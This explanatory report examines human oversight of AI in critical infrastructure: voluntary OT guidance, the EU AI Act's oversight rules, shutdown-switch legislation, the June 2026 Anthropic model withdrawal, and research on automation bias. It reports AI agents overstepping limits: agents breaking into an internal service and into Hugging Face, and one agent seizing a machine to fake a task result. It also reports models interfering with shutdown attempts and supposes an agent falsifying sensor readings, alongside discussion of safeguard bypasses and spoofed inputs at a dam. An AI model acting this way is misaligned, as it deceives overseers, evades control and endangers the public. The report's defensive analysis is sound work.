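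It might, because the behaviour did not begin with hacking tasks. On May 8, an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it could not open. It tried and failed to break into an internal service to get online. Another agent had to publish a social media post that showed a particular update time, but its tools could not set the time. It took control of the machine and changed the time, and the training process rewarded it.

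A plant could give an agent a similarly impossible task. Suppose a water utility tells an agent to keep the chlorine reading within a certain range, but the sensor is faulty. If the agent has enough access, it could meet the target by altering the reading instead of reporting the fault. The operator's screen would then show a safe chlorine level even if the water was unsafe. Nobody has reported such a case, but it could happen without an attacker or a hacking task.

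However, OpenAI had created conditions that no sensible utility would. It gave the agents hacking tasks, removed safeguards, let some of them work far longer than its products allow, and launched tens of thousands at once. In OpenAI's later experiments, the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases when they ran with the instructions and software that its customers use. The predictive models that plants tend to run close to their equipment also cannot search for software flaws or recruit other agents.

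A hundredfold reduction is large, but it may not be enough when many agents are running. Applied to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, it would leave:

700 ÷ 100 = 7

Seven agents might never have gained the momentum that drew in hundreds of others. But a single agent found the login credentials that gave access to Hugging Face, and another was the first to run commands on its servers. The warning therefore applies most to language-model agents that can use general software tools and reach a plant's network, and hardly at all to a narrow model that predicts when a pump will need maintenance.

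A plant operator could also face a harder version of the decision OpenAI's on-call staff made on June 27. If the staff had stopped their test, they would have lost some time and computing power. An operator who sees an odd alert about an agent that seems to be doing its job may have to risk interrupting the water supply to stop the agent.

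## Official rules for human oversight of AI in industrial control

Operators can respond faster to an odd alert about a plant's AI if the plant already has rules for what the AI may do without human approval and a plan for running without it. Two official texts deal with such rules and plans. In December 2025, American, Australian and allied agencies published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology (OT). The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its rules for AI in infrastructure do not apply until December 2027.

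### The December 2025 guidance

The guidance from CISA, ASD's ACSC, the NSA and six other agencies has four principles. Operators should understand the particular risks of AI, consider whether a given use in OT justifies them, decide who is responsible for the system and how to test it, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

Under the second principle, plants should check whether an established technology would do the job before they turn to AI. The agencies give the example of a fictional company that wants to use AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and cut downtime by a quarter. If the AI is wrong, the company may replace a part too early. That is less harmful than opening the wrong valve, so predicting failures is a sensible first use of AI.

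Besides hallucination and the loss of manual skills, the agencies worry about drift, in which a predictive model becomes less accurate as the plant changes. Staff who rely on AI may miss a danger that the AI misses. AI can also give intruders new ways in, especially if it needs an internet connection. To use AI, a plant often has to collect its operating data in one place, and someone who steals those data can plan a more precise attack.

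False alarms are another risk because they distract operators. The agencies want plants to know how false alarms compare in number with real faults. Suppose an AI checks a gate once a minute and raises a false alarm in one check out of 1,000. Real faults occur twice a year, and it catches both. A year has 525,600 minutes, so:

525,600 × 0.001 ≈ 526 false alarms a year

2 ÷ (526 + 2) ≈ 0.4 percent of alarms are real

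An AI that is right 99.9 percent of the time would still teach its operators to ignore it.

The guidance distinguishes AI that recommends changes from AI that makes them. Engineers can review recommendations through the plant's existing process for approving changes, as they would any other proposal. Where an AI changes the control logic itself, the agencies suggest requiring a person to step in at certain points, such as when a value crosses a safety limit or equipment changes state.

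Plants should set thresholds in advance for falling back to conventional automation or manual control, so that staff do not have to debate during an emergency whether the AI has become too unreliable. Contracts should let the operator, rather than the vendor, turn AI features on and off. The agencies also advise asking whether a product works without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud. This matters during an attack, because a plant that isolates itself from outside networks would lose any AI that depends on that connection.

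Although the agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions, their guidance does not rule out all AI in safety work. They note that some modern controllers already run small predictive models that help keep equipment in a known safe state. But they warn that AI may not meet the strict safety standards that infrastructure requires, and that international technical standards for AI mostly suit office systems. A plant therefore can't assume a product is suitable because it meets an AI standard, and must do much of the testing itself. Small utilities will find this hard, and the guidance does not require them to do it.

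### Which infrastructure AI the EU counts as high-risk

The AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those used for purposes listed in its Annex III. The annex's current text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, includes AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This infrastructure category does not include hospitals, but the annex separately lists AI that decides which emergency patients to treat first.

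The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret the infrastructure category strictly. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the category a "narrow gateway". To qualify under the draft, an AI system must directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm and be used by an organisation that its government has formally identified as critical under a separate EU directive. A town waterworks without that status would be outside the category even if its AI did the same job as a large city's.

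The draft classifies an AI pressure sensor in a drinking water network as high-risk, along with a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water, but not software that forecasts electricity demand. It also says to consider whether a backup system would prevent the harm if the AI failed. This could reward a plant for installing independent protection, since its AI might then fall outside the high-risk rules.

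Some of the examples are hard to reconcile. The draft treats an AI that detects anomalies on a power grid as high-risk if it supports decisions about matters such as shutdowns, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check, because it then only "enriches" the operator's decision. Yet the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that, under the same draft, human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. A supplier could plausibly describe the same product either way.

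A listed system also does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does only a narrow procedural task. The supplier makes this assessment itself, but must document it and register the system.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, partly to clarify what a safety component is. The regulation excludes AI used only for purposes such as efficiency or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The resulting definition seems broader than the May draft, which concentrates on whether a system has a protective purpose. For example, an AI that adjusts a dam's gates to earn more from electricity has a commercial purpose, but its failure could flood people downstream. The draft is not binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned a final version by the end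 of 2026.

Whether this category covers a dam depends largely on the listed sectors. A hydropower dam fits under electricity supply, and a drinking water reservoir under water supply, if the owner has critical status. A dam that only controls floods, like the one on Bowman Avenue in New York, supplies neither, so in Europe it would apparently fall outside this category, however dangerous its gates were.

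AI used solely for cybersecurity is outside the category too. The draft's example is software that monitors a grid's communication networks and warns staff about possible intruders, while running separately from the systems that control the grid. Excluding it is reasonable, because a mistaken warning does not move any equipment. A defensive agent that can stop a pump or disconnect a controller is harder to classify. Its supplier could say that its only purpose is cybersecurity, but a mistake could endanger people, which under the July amendment suggests treating it as a safety component. The final guidelines could settle this by classifying such tools according to what they can do to equipment, regardless of how suppliers describe them.

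### What Article 14 requires, and from when

Article 14 of the AI Act deals with human oversight. It requires suppliers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias;
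- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The article requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Either a human in the loop or a human on the loop could satisfy it, so a person does not have to approve each action. The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely, for instance by their faces. Two people must generally confirm such a match separately before anyone acts on it. A wrongly opened spillway gate could hurt more people than a mistaken match, so a utility could voluntarily adopt the same two-person rule for its largest gates.

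Oversight is also meant to be one protection among several. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists the Act's other requirements for high-risk AI, including data governance, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that remain after suppliers meet these requirements, so a supplier can't leave an AI open to tampering and rely on the operator to notice.

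These rules do not apply to infrastructure AI yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the July amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate, the rules take effect on August 2, 2028.

Systems already in use before the deadline are exempt unless their design changes significantly. If a supplier lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, but private operators have no final date. Since industrial equipment often stays in service for fifteen years, a private power company could install an exempt system in November 2027 and still be using it in 2042.

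The exemption could also discourage maintenance. A model that has drifted needs retraining, but a company might put this off if it feared that regulators would treat the new version as a significant design change.

### An AI that proposes gate settings at a dam

A hypothetical hydropower dam has a lake of two square kilometres. Water flows in at 100 cubic metres a second and the gates release it at the same rate, so the level is steady. An AI calculates how far to open the gates from the lake level and the weather forecast.

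An intruder then falsifies the level readings so that the lake appears to rise by a metre in an hour. The AI classifies this as a flood and calculates that the dam should release 500 cubic metres a second. That release would send a sudden surge towards anyone standing by the river below.

**If the AI is only an adviser**, it shows its proposed setting, which takes effect only if the operator decides to enter it in the SCADA software. But the AI and the operator's screen both depend on the same corrupted sensor reading, so the false level on the screen seems to be independent evidence that the AI's advice is right.

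The operator needs a measurement that reaches the control room by another route. A river gauge upstream would be enough, if another organisation runs it over its own connection. A metre of water across the lake is two million cubic metres, so the inflow would have to exceed the release by:

2,000,000 m³ ÷ 3,600 s ≈ 556 cubic metres a second

If the upstream gauge still shows 100 and there has been no heavy rain on the lake, the rise can't be real. The operator could also send someone to read a scale painted on the dam wall. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check readings this way, using other sensors or their own senses.

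**If the AI needs approval**, it prepares the command and the operator clicks to accept or refuse it. The operator still decides, but accepting false advice now takes less effort than typing in a new setting. An operator who has approved hundreds of sound proposals may not think to check the river gauge. That independent reading should therefore appear beside the approval button, with a warning if it contradicts the AI.

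If the approval step is part of the AI's own software, an intruder who takes over that software may be able to skip the step. So a separate system between the AI and the gate controller should hold the command until the operator approves it.

**If a person only supervises**, the AI opens the gates immediately. The operator sees a rising lake and opening gates, just as in a correct response to a flood. A river gauge that the operator has to remember to check is no longer enough, because the water is already on its way. The independent reading has to trigger an alarm automatically or, better, stop the gates from opening. One option is a float switch with its own wiring that prevents a large release unless the water has reached a certain height.

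A limit on how fast the AI may open the gates also gives the operator time. Suppose the operator takes half an hour to notice the problem. Without a limit, the gates would release an extra 400 cubic metres a second for 1,800 seconds, or 720,000 cubic metres. If the AI could add only 20 cubic metres a second every fifteen minutes, starting at once, the extra water would come to:

(20 × 900) + (40 × 900) = 54,000 cubic metres

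That is less than a thirteenth as much, and the river would rise gradually. But the limit would also slow the response to a real flood, so the dam would need a way for a person to lift it after checking an independent reading.

The intruder could do the opposite and freeze the level reading during a real flood. Suppose 300 cubic metres a second flows in while the gates still release 100. The lake would rise by 36 centimetres an hour and use up two metres of spare height in about five and a half hours. Because the reading would not change, the AI would not propose opening the gates. Human approval can block a harmful proposal, but here the operator would have no proposal to review. Under all three arrangements, the operator would need an independent high-water alarm or would have to read the scale on the wall regularly, perhaps every two hours.

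Pressing Article 14's stop button might leave the dam's gates where they are, which is not safe in a rising flood. The dam would also need conventional automation or a trained person ready to take over.

### What an intruder gains by capturing a plant's own AI

The obvious objection to both texts is that attackers will ignore them.

An intruder who takes control of a plant's own AI gains whatever powers the plant has given it. At a dam, for example, an intruder who controlled an AI adviser could only give operators bad advice. If the AI could send commands with an operator's approval, the intruder would still have to get harmful commands past the operator. If the AI could act alone, the intruder could open the gates. Oversight rules cannot prevent the break-in, but they can limit what the intruder can do afterwards.

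An AI built to run the gates would have to contain much of the plant-specific knowledge that attackers usually lack, so capturing one could be especially valuable to them. If the AI could also act on that knowledge, an intruder might cause the physical effect they planned without months of study.

The agencies also prefer the plant to send data out to the AI without giving the AI lasting access back into the OT network. A one-way link suits an AI that only gives advice, because an intruder who captures the AI can't use the link to reach the equipment. An AI that sends commands, even ones that need approval, can't rely on a one-way link because its commands need a path back to the equipment. This is a strong reason to keep an AI as an adviser unless the benefit of faster control is large.

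So far, human oversight of a plant's own AI is mostly a precaution. Investigators have not reported that intruders used such AI at the Norwegian dam, the Polish plants or the Minnesota water utilities. The intruders reached the controls by simpler means, and oversight of the AI would not have stopped them. A separately wired float switch might stop a harmful gate movement whether or not intruders use the plant's AI, because it responds to the water level, not to commands.

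## Shutdown switches: the laws and bills, and what a switch can reach

Lawmakers have proposed shutdown switches that would stop an AI model wherever its developer runs it, or return a whole plant to human control. These are much broader than a float switch at a dam, which stops one gate. California's legislature voted to require such a shutdown switch in 2024, but the governor vetoed the bill. Montana removed a similar requirement from a bill in 2025. In June 2026, the US government used export rules to make Anthropic withdraw two models within hours.

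### California's "full shutdown"

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (SB 1047, 2024) covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. Under the bill, a developer had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before training such a model. That meant stopping the training and every copy or modified version of the model that the developer controlled. The requirement did not cover copies on other people's computers, whether the developer had published the model's files or thieves had stolen them.

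The bill counted a cyberattack on critical infrastructure as a "critical harm" if it caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and if a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it. No known AI-assisted attack on infrastructure has come close to either threshold. The bill made an exception for information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. A developer might have relied on this exception if its model had only repeated an industrial controller's manual, but could hardly have done so if its agent had carried out the attack.

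Developers also had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, and to state in writing the conditions for ordering one. With such conditions, OpenAI's on-call staff might have had something to compare the June 2026 alert with. A company could still have written its conditions so narrowly that they never applied.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, argued that AI companies themselves acknowledged the risks but faced no binding restrictions. After the veto, he said in a statement from his office that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

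Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) does not mention the shutdown requirement. Newsom's main objection was to how the bill chose which models to cover. He wrote that a threshold based on cost and computing power could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems can do.

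The point about small models holds for infrastructure. A predictive model that sets a dam's gates could flood a valley, even if it cost a tiny fraction of $100 million to train. This supports adding rules for small models in dangerous places, but it does not show that large models need no rules. Waiting for evidence is also risky. A 2025 California Assembly analysis quotes the International AI Safety Report, which warned that early measures might prove unnecessary but that waiting could leave society unprepared. Most of the evidence about AI agents in real attacks dates from after the veto.

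A year later Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, which has no shutdown requirement. It also omits SB 1047's annual outside audits, its ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, and its duties for companies that rent out computing power. It still requires published safety plans and incident reports, and it protects whistleblowers. According to the California Assembly, amendments limited the safety plans to large developers, and developers making less than $500 million have to produce only a less stringent transparency report.

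The amendments also made some categories of incident reportable only if they cause harm. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, so their escape might not have been reportable as a loss of control. This is a loss, because a harmless escape gives regulators a chance to find out, before anyone gets hurt, that a company is slow to use its switch.

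### Montana's law, before and after

In January 2025 Daniel Zolnikov, a Montana state senator, introduced a bill that put the duty on whoever uses AI to run a plant. It addressed how the plant keeps running after the AI stops, a question SB 1047 left mostly open. The table compares the bill as introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), with the version that became law, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025).

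| Subject | As introduced | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Turning off the AI | The operator must be able to disable its control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time" | No requirement |
| Running without the AI | The operator must have a fallback and a backup plan, and test them | No requirement |
| Risk management policy | Required, with a review every year | Required, but only after the system is in use |
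| AI in scope | Any machine-learning system that wholly or partly controls a critical facility | Only "critical" AI, with exceptions that include cybersecurity software |

Zolnikov requested the change, according to the Montana Legislature's copy of the amendment. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* describes it as softening the rules from a shutdown to a policy. The governor signed the act on April 16, 2025. Montana does not require a shutdown switch, although Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still lists the act under a title about "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure".

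The remaining requirements in Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) are weak. The act sets no deadline for the policy and no penalty for failing to write one, and it accepts a plan that the operator has already prepared for the federal government. It applies only when an AI system makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision", which it does not define. Other American AI laws use that phrase for decisions about people, such as loans and jobs, so it is unclear whether opening a valve counts. The act also directs operators to a standard called "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently a misprint for ISO/IEC 42001.

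The act's main purpose is to restrain government. A public body that restricts lawful private use of computing must show that the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. The original bill listed the ability to shut down an AI-controlled facility as an example of such an interest, but the final text replaced it with having a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so a county could still defend a shutdown rule in court, but it could no longer cite shutdown as a listed example, which would have been its easiest argument.

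### A proposed ban and a proposed compact

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would stop companies from building the most dangerous AI systems. It has not become law. According to the magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress.

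Reason argues that the bill would criminalise today's AI. If so, it would cover models that attackers and defenders already use. If the list of traits is narrower, the bill would do little about attacks like the one at Monterrey, which needed nothing close to superintelligence. Either way, it could not recall model files that people have already downloaded, and would be hard to enforce against developers abroad.

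On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement there could apply to most leading developers, which no national law does.

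So far the compact is a list of subjects. Governments could easily sign a promise of "human control" while meaning anything from human approval of each action to a shutdown switch kept locked away. For infrastructure, the compact would usefully specify who can order a stop, how fast it must take effect and how the service continues afterwards. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill, so British operators may wait some time for those details.

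### How the June 2026 withdrawal worked

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a government order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Gizmodo's *Feds' legal basis for ban on Anthropic's most powerful models* reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access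 for everyone.

The shutdown worked. By Anthropic's account, the company had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, and it disabled access that same day. But the shutdown also cut off Americans, although the order was aimed at foreigners, because Anthropic had no way to separate the two groups.

Anthropic's other models stayed available. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some organisations, including Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, also kept access to an older preview version of Mythos, which Anthropic had limited to roughly 200 testers. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access.

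Restoring the models took much longer than withdrawing them. On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, under terms quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on June 30 after a review of the security concerns, according to Miller's (2026) *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 became available again on July 1, nineteen days after it was withdrawn.

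The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, and names eight, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but naming the models made the claim easier to check. If the claim is right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 that evening could have done the same work with another model within minutes.

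The eventual fix was much narrower than the withdrawal. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to recognise the technique in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99 percent of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. When it blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

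About 100 security professionals published a letter against the withdrawal on June 15. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports their argument that it took the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", while the Chinese company Zhipu AI was offering an alternative. The existence of alternatives somewhat weakens the claim that defenders were harmed, since they could use those models too. But Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding software flaws, and a security team needs time to rebuild its tools. Nineteen days without the models is a long time, because attackers can exploit a newly published flaw in less than a day.

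### What each switch can reach

The June order dealt with the easiest case, a hosted model with a cooperative provider. Other systems are harder to stop.

| Where the AI runs | Who can stop it | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The provider | Tools the model has already written, and competitors' models |
| A developer's own agents | The developer | Any copies it has lost track of |
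| A plant's own AI | The plant's operator | Pumps and gates, which then need another form of control |
| Downloaded open-weight model | The person running it, or the owner of the computers | Every other copy |
| A copy run by an attacker | The attacker, or the owner of the computers after finding it | Every other copy |

The provider of a hosted model can ban a single account or withdraw the model from everyone. Either step stops an attack only if the attacker still needs that model. The scripts for Siemens controllers could run without a model, and the attackers who stole data from Mexican ministries in spring 2026 could switch to another one.

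**A developer's own agents** should be easier to stop, because the developer owns the computers. But it has to know where every copy is running, and OpenAI at first did not know this after the Hugging Face break-in. Some models have sometimes interfered with attempts to shut them down in laboratory tests, so a switch should cut off an agent's computers and credentials without relying on the agent to cooperate.

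An operator can shut down **a plant's own AI**, and the European Union's AI Act will require a stop function for high-risk systems. Ensuring that somebody or something takes over the pumps is harder, and Montana's original bill addressed that problem. A plant that rents its AI also faces the risk that the vendor will turn the service off.

**An open-weight model** has no central switch. SB 1047 did offer a partial substitute. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to be able to shut down the machines on which a customer trained or ran a model. The duty applied only to customers using enough computing power to train a model above the bill's threshold. The smallest cluster in the bill's scope could perform 10²⁰ calculations a second, so reaching the threshold would have occupied all of it for:

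10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

Renting a few machines to run a finished model uses a tiny fraction of that. The provision might have caught a company secretly training a new model, but it would never have covered an ordinary attacker.

**An attacker's copy** of a model may run on hardware the attacker owns. Only the police could stop it there, and they would have to find it first. If it runs on victims' computers, as the Toronto worm did, each victim can unplug only their own machine. A utility can still disconnect its plant from outside networks, whatever model the attacker uses.

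### Objections and replies

A switch cannot reach open-weight models, so critics can reasonably say that it restricts law-abiding users but not attackers. Supporters can answer that withdrawing a dangerous hosted model would still give utilities months to prepare before open-weight models catch up. That answer is convincing only if the hosted model can do something that available alternatives cannot. In June, according to Anthropic's tests, the technique in question gave attackers nothing new.

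A switch also protects against accidents. Open weights matter less in these cases because if a company's own agent goes wrong, nobody at the company is trying to move it to a private computer.

**Sudden loss of a service** is a more practical worry for hospitals and utilities. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned companies that had built Fable 5 into their operations to expect interruptions, even if all their staff were American. It described no hospital or plant that lost service. The models had been out for only three days, so few operators could have come to depend on them. A withdrawal after three years might be much more disruptive.

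Suppose a town's water utility lets a hosted model schedule its pumps. If the tank holds 600 cubic metres and the town uses 100 an hour, staff have six hours to take over after a shutdown, which is ample if they still know how. On a power grid, supply and demand must match from second to second, so an AI that helped balance them could not be switched off without an immediate replacement. The main safeguard is therefore to limit what may depend on the AI at all. An operator can also keep conventional automation ready and practise switching to it, as the first draft of Montana's bill would have required. SB 1047's requirement that developers consider disruption to infrastructure was a weaker protection, because a developer may not know which plants use its model.

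**A shutdown switch could itself become a target.** A single command that stops the AI at a hundred substations would help an attacker who wants to cause a blackout. In Poland in December 2025, intruders did much the same at one heat plant by putting its controllers into stop mode. No known attack has used an AI shutdown switch, but the danger grows with the number of plants that one switch controls. A separately wired switch that a person has to operate on site exposes only one plant. Where a remote switch is necessary, requiring two people to confirm the order would make a stolen password less useful.

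An attacker might be able to take a defensive tool away from its users without breaking into the switch, by provoking a shutdown with a misleading report. The June withdrawal followed one report of a weakness that Anthropic considers minor. An agreed way of judging such reports would offer some protection, and Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a technique for getting around safeguards on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The most urgent class would include a technique that attackers were already using to devastate power grids. The Amazon finding would probably have scored low on the first measure. But Anthropic helped to design the criteria after the event, so governments should want a say in them.

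**Governments could misuse the power** to order a shutdown, for example to punish a company or favour its competitors. There is no proof that this happened in June, but the secrecy made it hard to rule out. Just Security noted that the government had not published the order, its reason or its legal basis. Gizmodo reported that Lutnick's letter did not mention cybersecurity. Lawfare considered the use of export rules at least plausible, unlike the government's "legally dubious" attempt earlier in the year to label Anthropic a supply chain risk.

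A Harvard Law Review essay was more critical. Export rules restrict the release of technology to foreigners, but someone who uses a hosted model receives only its answers, not the model. The letter still required a licence for the models, without identifying any output too sensitive to export.

The government's best reply is that some dangers require immediate action. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a company by letter, with immediate effect, because the usual public consultation would take far too long. Consultation would also be too slow if an AI agent were opening circuit breakers across a region. This justifies letting officials act first, but not letting them keep their reasons secret for weeks. A law could allow an immediate order that expires after a few days unless the government persuades a court to extend it. Anthropic itself says governments should be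 able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

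## Whether human supervision works at machine speed

An AI agent opening circuit breakers across a region could do much of its damage before an operator had read the first alarm. Power companies have handled events at that speed for decades, and they handle the fastest ones without consulting a person.

### Relays that act alone, and operators who saw nothing

When a tree touches a high-voltage line, the current surges and the voltage falls. A protective relay at the end of the line divides the voltage by the current. If the result is low enough to indicate a short circuit, the relay opens the breakers to disconnect the line. This can take less than a tenth of a second, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

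The blackout that the task force investigated affected about 50 million people. It began in the part of Ohio served by the utility FirstEnergy, where the control room's alarm software stalled at about 14:14. The control room had no second alarm to warn that the first had failed. The computers still collected correct measurements, but the operators would have had to check them screen by screen to find trouble, and they didn't know they needed to.

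At 14:32 on 14 August 2003, a neighbouring power company phoned FirstEnergy about a line that had briefly tripped. The operator had no alarm or log of it and dismissed the report. FirstEnergy's IT staff received automatic messages about failed servers and restarted one, but did not tell the control room. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), an investigation by the grid reliability organisation NERC, found that more than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect that their alarms were not working.

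Meanwhile, three major lines hit overgrown trees and shut off. A fourth tripped just before 16:06, which the task force considers the last moment when anyone could have prevented the cascade. The operators therefore had almost two hours to act. Over the next seven minutes, more than 500 generating units at 265 power plants went offline, too fast for people to intervene.

Relays helped the blackout spread. Many had a long-range backup setting that could not distinguish a heavily loaded line from one with a distant short circuit. They automatically disconnected overloaded lines that had no fault, which pushed more power onto the remaining lines and overloaded those too.

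The 2003 blackout therefore shows weaknesses in both human and automatic protection. The operators had enough time to act but too little information, and the relays, though fast enough, could not interpret their measurements. Relays work well against ordinary faults, so the blackout does not justify removing them.

### Why a relay can act without approval

A relay can take only one action, on one line, when its measurements cross limits that engineers have chosen. The engineers can test it with artificial readings. They use their judgement when they choose the limits, long before a fault occurs, and can correct the limits if they turn out to be wrong.

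An AI agent that manages a network may choose among thousands of commands, and a sentence that an attacker planted in a log file may affect its choice. Nobody can list in advance everything the agent might do. The good record of relays therefore supports fast automatic action of a limited kind, but it is little evidence that an agent would be safe without supervision.

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) gives a rule for when to rely on people. If operators can leave a failing process for several minutes while they work out what is happening, they can shut it down by hand. If the process can fail within seconds and without warning, it needs a reliable automatic response, whatever that costs. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

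Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that operators asked to check a computer's decisions have been given "an impossible task". A company installs the computer because it controls the plant better than an operator can, then asks the operator to supervise it. But the computer may decide faster, and weigh more factors, than any person could, so the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

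People also have trouble staying attentive to a display on which little happens. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot reliably notice a rare problem. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

Operators' manual skills also fade without practice. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may be clumsy when taking over, and will usually have to do so when the process is already behaving strangely. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for that. The most reliable automation may require the most training because it gives operators the least practice. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or time on a simulator.

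Minnesota's water operators managed by hand in July 2026, but they had fairly simple equipment and some time to respond. Someone supervising an AI that makes several decisions a second would have neither advantage.

### What people do with wrong advice

Bainbridge relied largely on experience with industrial plants and aircraft. More recent experiments measure what happens when an AI gives people bad advice.

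In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 doctors diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received the model's normal recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The doctors given normal recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the errors scored 73.3 percent, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

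The adjusted difference was 14 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 percent of the doctors consulted the AI. The effect on those who read the bad advice was therefore probably larger.

Better design can recover some of this loss. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a similar trial with 72 doctors. The group that saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case scored 7.6 points higher than the other group (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings came from three other AI models, so they would be less useful if all the models made the same mistake. A river gauge beside a dam operator's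 approval button would not have that weakness, because its reading does not come from an AI model.

Automation bias may be less universal than these trials suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had little reason to check the advice carefully. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker among experts doing tasks that resembled their own work. An operator who has run a plant for twenty years may therefore do better than the average participant.

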